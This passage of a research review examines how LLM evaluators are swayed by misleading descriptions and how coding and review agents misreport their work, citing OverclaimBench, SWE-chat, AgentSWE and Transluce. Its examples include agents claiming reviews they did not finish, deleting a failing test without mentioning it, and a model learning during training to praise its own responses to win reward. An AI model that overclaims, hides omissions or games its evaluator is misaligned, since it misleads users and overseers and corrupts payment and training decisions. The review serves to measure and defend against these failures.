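Tapwal and colleagues also tested whether the labels changed the explanations when the verdict stayed the same. They report that the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are implausible as average distances, because two explanations of the same choice would then be close to opposite in meaning. They may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably, which the paper also defines.

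The explanations matched the label's wording in about 43% of cases for Mistral-7B and 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, but in at most 10% for the other three models. Some explanations would match by chance, so even the higher rates need to be compared with the rate for explanations written without labels. These results are suggestive evidence for the first two models and little evidence for the other three.

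The verdicts make a stronger case against trusting the explanations. If a model chooses between equivalent summaries almost at random, then picks the one with the LLM label every time, the label has decided the matter. An explanation that praises that summary's accuracy or fluency leaves out the real cause. (The labels had much less effect when the models had to write down quoted evidence before choosing.)

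### How to treat a valid appeal

An evaluator that never changed its mind would get a perfect ERS of 1, but it would also leave every mistaken rejection in place. A fair measure has to count both the wrong verdicts that an appeal corrects and the right ones that it overturns:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × correction rate) − (share right × abandonment rate)

In Dutta and Moharir's first version, 68% of the original verdicts agreed with human preferences. When challenged, the evaluators corrected 54% of the wrong verdicts and abandoned 45% of the right ones. Wrong verdicts were more likely to change, but there were more right verdicts to lose, so accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points.

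Going by Kim and Khashabi's rates, judging the two answers side by side on appeal improves accuracy if fewer than about 64% of the contested answers were right to begin with. If the appeal is a flat assertion, the limit is about 55%. These limits come from multiple-choice questions and would differ in other tasks. Whether appeals improve accuracy therefore depends on which verdicts people contest. If submitters appeal mainly when they have a good case, most contested rejections may be mistakes and hearing them will help. An agent that automatically appeals every rejection removes that advantage.

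Human reviewers face the same problem. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR 2024 and 2025, where authors could answer their reviewers before the final decision. After these rebuttals, 75% to 81% of scores stayed the same, 17% to 23% rose and about 1% fell, so arguing carried almost no risk of a lower score. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that clarifications backed by evidence were more likely to raise a score than vague defences. This is only an association, since better papers probably have more evidence behind them, but a good evaluator would show the same pattern.

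If the agent in the Beppu booking had corrected the date after its wrong click and the evaluator had missed the correction, a valid appeal would point to the later screenshot showing 30 March. The evaluator could check the screenshot and should reverse its verdict if the date is there. An appeal citing a travel expert's approval would give the evaluator nothing to check.

Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting a disagreement as a new evaluation in a fresh session. Kapetanovic and colleagues' results suggest leaving the old verdict out of that session, since GPT-4.1 corrected about half as many errors when it could see the earlier label. Dutta and Moharir suggest, but did not test, requiring the evaluator to identify a substantive error in its first judgment before it may change its preference. Evaluators can write plausible reasons for choices that a label caused, so this requirement would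 help only if the error is specific enough for someone else to confirm by checking the work.

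## How often agents misreport their own work

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the misleading description or told a model to write it. Agents also misdescribe their work when nobody asks them to or is trying to fool an evaluator. Published rates range from about one in 1,000 coding sessions to four in five incomplete reviews, in large part because researchers counted different things.

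### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduced OverclaimBench, which gives agents long but feasible review jobs and compares their accounts of the work with their logs. The five jobs are a security audit (100 files), a check of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files), a review of mathematical proofs (240 files) and a sprint plan based on a software team's backlog (519 files). For each job, the agent writes a one-page brief and explains how it scoped its review. The prompts don't pressure the agent to lie, and each job's files fit within every proprietary model's context window.

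The researchers ran each of the 12 models 20 times on each job. Eight proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code jobs, which left 1,140 runs. Newer releases have since overtaken several of these models.

A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it reached the agent or one of its subagents (helper agents that take on part of the job). Even by this lenient rule, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs.

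| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Skipped files and said so | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

The last two rows together make up the 80.4% of incomplete runs that the researchers call misleading. They amount to 54.6% of all runs.

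In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Other accounts were true but misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and the agent had never seen the contents of 85 modules. Claude Opus 5 gave a much better account of one proof review, reporting that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and naming the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap.

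Every model gave misleading reports in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 usually didn't mention that its work was incomplete, and it made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs. All of Claude Opus 5's misleading reports falsely claimed a complete review. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more open about incomplete work than the others.

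These figures mean that at most 366 of the 775 claims of full coverage in this setting, or 47%, were true. That maximum assumes that every agent that touched all the files claimed to have done so.

The rates could be too low, because a run can touch a file without reading most of it. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% took in less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6 Sol said that it had read all 240 proofs after receiving 57% of their lines, and the researchers didn't count this as an overclaim. An LLM evaluator sorted the accounts, and its errors could push the rates either way. It gave the same answer in all eight repeats for 91.1% of the incomplete runs, though it could have repeated the same mistake each time. When its answers varied, they mostly switched between a false claim and silence, which doesn't affect the 80.4%.

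### What the unread files concealed

The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a disabled fraud alarm or an incorrect proof step, and checked whether the brief reported them.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and said so | 76.8% |

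Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. The obvious reason is that they hadn't read the relevant lines. Across all runs, agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the evidence and 1.8% when they hadn't.

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects. This doesn't show that candid agents work less carefully, because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were harder to spot. But an admission isn't a sign of thorough work either. It is useful because a user who reads it knows not to assume the reviewed work is sound just because the brief lists no defects.

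### Dividing the work among subagents

Handing parts of a long review to subagents is an obvious way to get every file read. The researchers tested this with six Claude and GPT models in 1,200 further runs, requiring subagents in half of them and prohibiting them in the other half. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| | Prohibited | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
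| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading, share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The paper concludes that subagents increase coverage but don't improve honesty. This is right for incomplete runs, where admissions fell from 66 to 12. But fewer runs were incomplete, so a user would have received a misleading account about a third less often.

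The remaining incomplete runs may also have gone wrong in a different way. An agent that delegates the review of 50 files to a subagent may not realise that the subagent skipped three. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which the paper quotes, the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A main agent could therefore give a false account of the review while accurately passing on what its subagents told it.

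### Reports to real developers

OverclaimBench covers one kind of claim, in tasks that researchers designed. Yang and colleagues used *SWE-chat*, a dataset of coding sessions from open-source developers, to examine what agents reported to developers during real work.

The researchers drew 500 sessions at random and took one report of work from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and a second verified the annotations. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.2%. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, so some of these claims may have been true. They didn't count claims that the records couldn't settle, so the figure could be too low.

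Counting claims instead of reports gives a lower rate. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic detector on 2,356 of the annotated claims, and the detector's published scores imply that about 480 of them, or one in five, were unfaithful. A small group of reports seems to account for most of these. Most reports had no unfaithful claims, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more, so those 57 reports must contain roughly 330 of the 480.

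In a separate part of the study, Yang and colleagues looked at what agents get wrong by collecting cases in which an agent admitted that its claim was wrong or unsupported after a user challenged it. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, and a few claims fell into more than one.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
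| Misreported observations | 13.3% | It reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | It presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It called a new fix "deployed and healthy" after a health check on an older version |

These shares cover only mistakes that users noticed. A user will soon discover that a feature doesn't work but may never question a wrong explanation of why it failed, so the first category could be overrepresented.

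In one case of overstated success, a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode was hanging at start-up. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested its start-up routine in isolation, using a mock client (a stand-in for the program the plugin normally connects to). The test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then reported that the plugin "should start normally" and assured the user that start-up wouldn't hang. The user immediately tried again, and the plugin still hung.

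The agent had rebuilt the plugin, and the test had passed. But the test never used OpenCode's real services, so it would have passed even if the fault was in the connection to them. An evaluator that checked only whether the agent had run a successful test would have confirmed that part of the report and missed the problem. The word "should" and the request to try again made the report less certain, so this case is milder than a claim to have read 240 proofs.

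Users needed an average of 4.3 more turns (median three) to correct such reports. In the "Done" case, the agent had passed 225 tests before it pushed the changes to the wrong place. The user noticed only because the original pull request still showed conflicts.

### Claims that a project is complete

Agents have more to report on larger projects, so they have more chances to make mistakes. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build, extend or improve other AI agents. For the building and improvement tasks, they compared the coding agents' final reports with the logs, the delivered files and the feedback the coding agents had received.

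| Final report | Number | Contradicted by the records |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

All nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete. If nine of the 61 reports were picked at random, all nine would be completion claims only about 1.6% of the time. The sample is still small, however. None of the 21 admissions was unsupported, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13% among admissions.

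Four of the nine vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In another case, Qwen3.6 said its web-research agent was validated and every citation resolved. One round earlier, the evaluator had given the agent 5 out of 100 on both practice cases and reported that no citations matched.

The count of nine in 61 is low partly because Wang and colleagues didn't count a report as unsupported just because the delivered agent later failed. Most delivered agents did badly. In the building tasks, eleven runs ended development with scores of at least 90 out of 100, then averaged 9.9 on cases the builder hadn't seen. A builder could therefore report its development score truthfully and still badly mislead the customer about the product.

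The delivered agents also misreported their own work. In the tasks that extended existing agents, 13 of the 33 delivered versions had at least one test case in which they reported an outcome that their own logs or saved state contradicted. One reported that it had applied a change exactly once, when it hadn't applied it at all. AI tools proposed the labels behind this count, and the researchers reviewed them.

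### A small audit of claimed fixes

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked announcements of repairs on AITRAP, a live platform where AI agents work on shared problems. They found ten claims about specific code changes and looked for each change in the file named in the announcement. Four of the ten claims failed this check, which gives the paper's figure of 40%.

That figure doesn't mean that 40% of the fixes were missing, because the researchers found the relevant code for all four failures. In two cases, it was in a different file. In the third, it was in a file with the right name but in another directory. In the fourth, it was within the area they had searched, and they could no longer explain why the check had failed. The audit shows that the announcements were a poor guide to where the fixes were, but it didn't test whether the fixes worked.

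It is also weak evidence about AI agents in particular. Lei and Lei disclose that the human author operates the account that made the announcements, and they list two other accounts as based on language models. They also did all the checking themselves.

### Severe cases in 8,600 sessions

The lowest rates come from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce. It covered about 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own use of coding agents. An LLM evaluator looked for overselling, which includes declaring unfinished work done, overstating certainty and hiding errors. It marked a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production.

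The evaluator found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions. The study's summary gives a rate of around 2%, but that applies only to SWE-chat. The rate across both sets is about 1%.

In one of Zhang's examples, a developer wanted an agent to update a set of integration tests. The agent couldn't convert one of the tests, so it deleted that test. In its final message, the agent said it had converted the integration tests and didn't mention the deletion.

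### Why the rates differ

The table puts the main results side by side. Some of the percentages are calculated from published counts.

| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench | A gap the agent denied or didn't mention | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| OverclaimBench | The same | All 1,140 reviews | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 work reports | 37.2% |
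| Yang and colleagues | A false or unsupported claim | 2,356 claims | About 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | A report contradicted by the builder's records | 61 final reports | 14.8% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 3,627 Transluce sessions | 0.1% |

The 37.2% and 1.8% figures are the most useful to compare because both come from SWE-chat. The two studies didn't use identical sets of sessions, but a difference in the kind of work is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The severity threshold probably explains most of it. A miscounted task list makes a report unfaithful but would hardly count as flagrant or consequential.

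Yang and colleagues examined one report per session, while Zhang examined whole sessions, which give an agent more chances to misreport something. That difference should have narrowed the gap between their rates.

Different detection methods may have widened the gap between the two studies' results. Zhang refined the evaluator's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms about severe cases, which makes missed cases more likely. Yang and colleagues had two annotators check the claims against the records. When they simply asked GPT-6 Astra to look for unfaithful claims, it caught only about 60% of those the annotators had found.

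OverclaimBench's rates depend more on the type of task. It uses large, deeply nested collections because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and it warns against applying its rates to all agent work. It also asks every agent to explain the scope of its review, so every run gives the agent an occasion to misstate it, while in many ordinary sessions the question never comes up.

Differences in users, projects and models probably matter too. Zhang applied the same standard to both sets of sessions and found a rate about 18 times higher in one than in the other. She cautions against using these data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

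Anyone who runs an evaluator therefore can't take a single rate from this literature. For an evaluator that reads ordinary coding reports, 37.2% is the most relevant starting point, because any of those claims could influence a verdict. The 1.8% is closer to the rate of incidents a company would want to investigate. Neither figure measures how often a false claim would have changed a verdict, which also depends on what else the evaluator sees.

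### Error, omission and intent

Logs can show that an account is false, but they rarely show why. Some cases look like plain mistakes. GPT-5.5's final report on one improvement task described changes that weren't in the delivered version, because the benchmark delivers whichever version scores best in development and the agent had described a later one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made its own work look worse by reporting that two tasks had scored zero in every round, when one of them had scored 36 and 22.

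An agent can also misread the text it is given. OverclaimBench gave a model a single proof with a faulty step. In some runs, the model restated the step in its correct form, approved the proof, and said it had checked the proof line by line. The paper suggests, as an interpretation, that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text.

An omission is easy to establish when the log shows that the agent skipped something and its report doesn't mention it. Whether the omission misleads depends on what the reader could expect the report to include. The OverclaimBench prompts included a question about the scope of the review, so a report that didn't mention 85 unread modules failed to answer it. A developer who asks for a small bug fix wouldn't expect a list of every file the agent didn't open.

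Intent is much harder to show, because it requires evidence that the agent had the truth available when it wrote the report and that it meant to mislead. The deleted test nearly meets the first requirement, because the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then left this out of its summary. But in the same reasoning it described most of the core functionality as intact, so it may have treated the deletion as a minor detail. The 1.8% is also not a rate of deliberate deception, since a session could count as severe for its consequences alone. OverclaimBench avoids the question by defining an overclaim without reference to intent.

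In AgentSWE, the contradicted reports all claimed completion. This suggests that the agents weren't merely losing track of their work. If they had been, they should sometimes have reported less than they had done. OverclaimBench can't provide a similar check, because it labelled every run that touched all the files as complete, whatever the report said. A bias towards reporting success doesn't require a plan to deceive, because an agent might have learned to write reports that sound like finished work. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the work the same, vary what the agent stands to gain from a favourable report, and see whether its report changes.

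## Effects on payment, merging and training

An agent's gain from a favourable report depends on what the evaluator's verdict triggers. An acceptance can release a payment, merge code into a project or reward a model during training. Researchers have documented a model that learned during training to vouch for its own answers because doing so raised its reward. For payments and merging, harm is inferred from measured error rates and the rules that link a verdict to its result.

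### Escrow that pays on a verdict

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller meets an agreed condition. The Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), developed by the platform Virtuals Protocol, uses escrow for trade between AI agents. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in this kind of trade, describes its four phases. The two agents negotiate terms and sign an agreement, the payment and the deliverables go into escrow, an evaluator agent decides whether the deliverables meet the terms, and the money goes to the seller or back to the buyer.

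*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard that proposes a similar procedure for Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts. Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator, and a smart contract holds the fee.

| State of the job | Who can act | What happens to the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The client funds the job or cancels it | It moves into escrow if the client funds the job |
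| Funded | The provider submits work, or the evaluator rejects the job early | It stays in escrow, or returns to the client after a rejection |
| Submitted | Only the evaluator can accept or reject | It goes to the provider or back to the client |
| Funded or submitted, after the deadline | Anyone can trigger a refund | It returns to the client |

Suppose the traveller in the Beppu example hires an agent for $10 to make the booking. If the evaluator accepts the run with the wrong date, the contract pays the agent. The contract has no access to the booking. The agent submits only a short reference to its work, such as a file's digital fingerprint, and the evaluator may leave the reason for its verdict blank. There is no dispute procedure, so the traveller can't recover the $10 through the contract.

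The payment record may not reveal the mistake. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge") that the same reference and approval can accompany either good or bad work.

The fee may also be the smaller part of the loss, since the traveller would have a room for the wrong night. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes jobs that put only the fee at risk from jobs where the client hands over money before anyone can check the outcome. If an agent makes a bad currency trade, the client loses money before the evaluation, and even a correct rejection saves only the fee. The paper's proposed standard adds collateral from the provider, an underwriter that compensates the client for specified failures, and a way to dispute the result. But someone still has to decide whether the job failed, and a misleading description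 could affect that decision too.

### Bribery, collusion and persuasion

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many escrow evaluators are language models. ERC-8183 identifies an evaluator only by its blockchain address, which may belong to the client, a third party or a contract that verifies a proof, so the ledger doesn't show what kind of system reached a verdict. In an online discussion of *ERC-8183*, one developer described two evaluation services on a test network that reach their verdicts outside the blockchain and then report them to the contract.

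The sums at stake were probably still small in early 2026. Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8183's deployment as limited and ACP as confined to the Virtuals platform. They also cite an unaudited figure that agents on that platform traded more than $3 million without escrow or verification.

Published lists of threats to evaluators mostly concern dishonest evaluators. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can accept or reject whatever it likes. Mao and colleagues list four attacks:

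- a provider bribes the evaluator
- an attacker fills the pool of evaluators with fake identities
- one party controls both the provider and the evaluator
- an attacker inserts a malicious evaluator while the system is assigning one

They discuss persuasion only as a threat to negotiation. A proposal in the online discussion of *ERC-8183* has a similar focus. It would require evaluators to stake money and would assign them to jobs partly at random, to counter fake identities, poor incentives and collusion.

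One of the two threats Sun and colleagues examine is persuasion, in which language from the other party changes an honest agent's bid or evaluation while the relevant facts stay the same. This is close to the definition of a persuasion-sensitive verdict, but the studies they cite on this threat concern negotiation, shopping and prompt injection, not the acceptance of finished work.

Their economic analysis shows why a defence against bribery may not stop persuasion. Suppose each evaluator deposits a bond and may lose it after a false approval. Bribery stops being worthwhile when

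bond > gain from false approval / (approvals needed × chance of losing the bond)

If one approval is enough, a false approval is worth $1,000 to the provider, and the chance of losing the bond is 50%, the bond must exceed $2,000 to make cheating unprofitable. But an attacker can also cause an honest error with a misleading description. If the description costs $1 to write and works one time in four, each success costs $4 on average, whatever the size of the bond.

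A bond could still help indirectly, because an operator that loses money on mistakes has a reason to choose an evaluator that is harder to sway. Sun and colleagues note two obstacles to such penalties. Subjective tasks may not produce enough evidence to prove that an approval was wrong, and penalizing only wrong approvals may encourage evaluators to refuse good work.

Crapis and colleagues recommend staking or a reputation system for valuable jobs. They suggest ERC-8004, a public registry of agents and feedback about them, and advise counting completed jobs in the provider's favour. A misleading description that won a provider payment would therefore also help it get the next job.

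The registry is currently a weak safeguard. Xiong, Li and colleagues studied it on three blockchains up to May 2026 in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). The median cost of faking or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of being coordinated fake identities. A companion registry for independent checks of agents' work had no confirmed deployment on the main networks.

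### What the extra acceptances cost

In *Gaming the Judge*, invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate from 29% to 56%. Suppose an evaluator with those rates reviews 1,000 deliverables, of which 600 are good, and accepts 90% of the good ones. Invented progress would raise the number of bad deliverables it accepts from 116 to 224, and their share of all accepted work from about 18% to 29%.

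| | False positive rate 29% | False positive rate 56% |
|---|---|---|
| Good work accepted | 540 | 540 |
| Bad work accepted | 116 | 224 |
| Total accepted | 656 | 764 |
| Good share of accepted work | 82% | 71% |

At $10 per acceptance, the client spends $1,080 more but gets no additional good work, so the cost of each good deliverable rises from $12.15 to $14.15.

The damage depends on how much of the submitted work is good. The next table keeps recall at 90%.

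| Good share of submitted work | Good share of accepted work, at 29% | Good share of accepted work, at 56% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 94% |
| 80% | 93% | 87% |
| 60% | 82% | 71% |
| 30% | 57% | 41% |
| 10% | 26% | 15% |

A client that hires reliable agents would barely notice the difference. For a client whose providers fail most of the time, acceptance was never strong evidence of good work, and the embellished descriptions weaken it further. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance falls from about 3.1 (0.90/0.29) to about 1.6 (0.90/0.56).

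The calculation assumes that every failed deliverable comes with a description of invented progress. If only a third did, the false positive rate would be 38%, the evaluator would accept 152 bad deliverables, and 78% of the accepted work would be good. Recall affects the result less. If the embellishment also raised recall to 95% in the original calculation, the good share of accepted work would rise only from 71% to 72%. The two error rates come from web tasks judged by a model that newer ones have since replaced, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't forecast losses in any real market.

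To trace real verdicts through to payment, Sun and colleagues asked 14 models to score 120 existing answers to user requests. Human ratings put 48 of the answers at or above a chosen standard and 72 below it. The researchers then passed the models' verdicts to an unmodified ERC-8183 contract on a local blockchain. The table shows four of the models, all from the Qwen family.

| Evaluator | Substandard answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) |
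|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

Qwen3.6 Plus approved 16 substandard answers and 23 good ones, so 41% of the payments it triggered were for substandard work. The contract correctly followed the verdict it received in all 3,840 settlements in the experiment.

As the evaluator, GLM-5.3 gave no usable verdict on 39 answers, nearly always because it used up its token allowance. Under ERC-8183, the client then gets a refund once the deadline passes, so the provider goes unpaid even if the work was good.

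This experiment didn't vary the descriptions, so it measured ordinary evaluator error, not persuasion. Its sample also artificially included equal numbers of answers at each human rating. It does show that an evaluator's mistakes affect what the escrow contract pays, so a mistake caused by a description would affect payment too.

### When a review decides a merge

The effect on merging depends on what other checks a change must pass. If the project's settings allow a merge with only an automated review's approval, and require no tests or approval from a person, the arithmetic above applies directly, with merges in place of payments.

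Suppose the project also requires tests, and these stop 75% of the 400 bad changes. The reviewer then sees 100 bad changes and accepts 29 with plain descriptions or 56 with embellished ones. Embellishment still nearly doubles the number of bad merges, but the increase is 27 instead of 108. This assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to accept a bad change whether or not the tests would have caught it.

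That assumption may fail for security holes. Ordinary tests check whether a feature works, and a program with a missing security check can pass all of them. The automated review may be the only step that could stop such a change, even in a project with many tests.

Human approval is most useful when the reviewer examines the code independently. A reviewer who reads the same misleading description, or who approves a change because the automated review was favourable, may repeat the evaluator's mistake.

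The direct evidence on merging comes from the experiments with Claude Code and CodeRabbit. Blunt assurances almost always failed, while tailored descriptions nearly always worked. No harmful code reached users in these experiments. Hua and colleagues illustrate the risk with a hypothetical subtle error by a coding agent, which could cause an outage, corrupt data or require expensive recovery work. A team can usually undo a merge, but that won't recover data the faulty code has already destroyed.

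### When embellishing pays better than repairing

A submitter with failed work can submit it unchanged, embellish the description or repair the work. Suppose the fee is $10, embellishing costs 10 cents and repairing the work costs $4. The acceptance rates are those in the calculation above.

| Choice | Extra cost | Chance of acceptance | Expected fee minus extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit unchanged | $0 | 29% | $2.90 |
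| Embellish the description | $0.10 | 56% | $5.50 |
| Repair the work | $4.00 | 90% | $5.00 |

The submitter does best by embellishing. If the evaluator ignored the embellishment, repairing would be the best choice.

The incentive to embellish is much stronger when a submitter has a limited budget. Four dollars pays for one repair, which adds 0.61 expected acceptances, or for 40 embellished descriptions, which add about 10.8. Such a submitter therefore gains by embellishing whenever it adds more expected acceptances per dollar than a repair does.

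When there is enough money for either option, acceptance per dollar is the wrong way to compare them. If the repair cost $3, it would yield $6.00 and beat embellishing, although embellishing would still buy far more acceptance per dollar. Here, a repair is the better choice only if it costs less than $3.50. If the evaluator ignored embellishment, that limit would rise to $6.10. Repairs costing between $3.50 and $6.10 are therefore worthwhile only if the evaluator ignores embellishment.

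This calculation leaves out what happens after payment. A client that discovers the wrong date may never hire the agent again, which gives the agent a reason to fix the work. That reason is weaker in a market where an agent can return under a new identity with a fake reputation.

Economists use the term moral hazard for problems in which a buyer pays for effort it can't observe. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) analyse a client that buys text from an AI provider and can't tell which model produced it, so the provider can save money by secretly using a cheaper one. The client can base payment only on a noisy evaluation, and it chooses a payment rule that makes the better model worth using for the provider.

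Embellishment isn't one of the provider's options in their model, but the same reasoning extends to it. To make repair at least as profitable as the alternative, the client must offer

fee = extra cost of repair / extra chance of acceptance

If the evaluator ignores embellishment, the provider's alternative is to submit the failed work unchanged, and the fee must be at least $4.00/0.61, or $6.56. If the evaluator is persuadable, the alternative is to embellish, and the fee must be at least $3.90/0.34, or $11.47. Honest providers would receive the higher fee too, so the client pays more for using a persuadable evaluator even when no provider embellishes.

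Saig and colleagues let the client buy a second, more accurate evaluation after seeing the result of the first. In one of their examples, the client runs a few tests on a set of bug fixes, then decides whether to run a larger suite. They prove that when the two evaluations are independent, the client can secure the provider's best effort at the lowest cost by paying for only one combination of results.

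In this example, the client would pay only for work that passes both evaluations. Suppose the second evaluation passes 95% of good work and 10% of bad work, whatever the description claims. Repaired work then earns the fee 85.5% of the time and embellished work 5.6% of the time. A fee of $4.88 is enough to make repair worthwhile, and the expected payment for repaired work drops from $10.32 to $4.17. The client saves money overall if each second evaluation costs less than about $6.80.

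A second evaluation isn't always worth buying. Saig and colleagues describe a case where good work is worth 2 units to the client and costs the provider 1, but the first evaluation reveals nothing. The client has to pay 1 unit to inspect the work and 1 to the provider, so it gains nothing. An evaluator that accepted every well-described submission would put its client in much the same position.

### Self-assertion learned from a reward

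A model can learn to embellish without being told to. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each response and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. If an evaluator supplies the reward, training can reinforce a sentence that sways the evaluator in the same way it reinforces a better answer.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, saw this happen at Meta while training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Each request came with a list of criteria, and an evaluator decided whether the response met each one. The response earned a reward of 1 if the evaluator decided it met them all, and 0 otherwise.

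In early experiments, the model began adding statements that it had followed every instruction or that its response was perfect. These statements misled the evaluator into giving undeserved rewards. The all-or-nothing reward may have strengthened the incentive to add them, because a response that failed on one criterion could get the full reward if the evaluator overlooked that failure. The researchers compared three ways of calculating the reward but did not report how often each led to such statements.

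One remedy was to train the evaluator on human judgments, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728. The other was to add two criteria to every list, requiring that the response be clean, without oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation, and that it not break off in its last sentence.

He and colleagues report that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. When they removed the criteria, the model again tended to produce self-praise or overlong responses that misled the evaluator. They support this with examples but give no rates, so it is unknown how large the problem was or how much the criteria reduced it. The criteria also target visible self-praise, so a false but relevant statement about how the model did the work would not obviously violate either criterion.

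The trained model did improve on tests of instruction-following. On the researchers' own benchmark, the share of responses that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, as judged by o3-mini, an OpenAI model that had not supplied the training reward. On IFEval, whose instructions can be verified without an LLM judge, the score rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%. IFEval left little room for improvement, so its small gain doesn't mean the larger one was false, but the larger one does depend on the judgments of another LLM evaluator.

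The mechanism in this case could also lead deployed agents to overclaim. If an evaluator rewards reports of finished work more often than honest reports of partial work, training will favour reporting that work is finished. He and colleagues studied responses to written requests, not agents' reports on long tasks, so their result doesn't establish that the agents in OverclaimBench or SWE-chat learned to overclaim this way.

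Persuadable evaluators could also affect training, because some developers might train a new model on work that an evaluator has accepted. In the calculation with 1,000 deliverables, the share of failed work in such a training set would rise from 18% to 29% if the description of every failed deliverable included invented progress. The new model would then also see each of those failures described as a success.

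## Warnings, repeated judging and withheld descriptions

An operator can try to protect an evaluator from misleading descriptions without giving it new evidence. The operator can warn the evaluator, have it judge the same work several times, make it write down evidence before it decides, or hide the description from it. Researchers have tested all four methods, mostly on models that newer ones have since replaced.

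### Warnings and rubrics

*Gaming the Judge* tested new instructions that warned evaluators not to trust the agent's reasoning and told them to rely on the user's goal, the agent's actions and the screenshots. The table shows how far invented progress raised the false positive rate with and without the warning.

| Evaluator | Rise without the warning (points) | Rise with the warning (points) | Share of the rise removed |
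|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 | 33% |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 32 | 11% |

The warning helped least where descriptions swayed evaluators most. One possible reason is that an evaluator can follow the warning only if it can tell from the screenshots what happened, and weaker models may not be able to do that.

The researchers also tried WebJudge, an existing method in which a model first lists the key points of the task that the agent must complete. This reduced the effect for some evaluators, but less consistently than the warning did. Several still had rises of 10 points or more under either defence. For the hotel booking in Beppu, the list would presumably include the check-in date. That would prompt the evaluator to check the date, but it could still rely on the agent's notes to do so.

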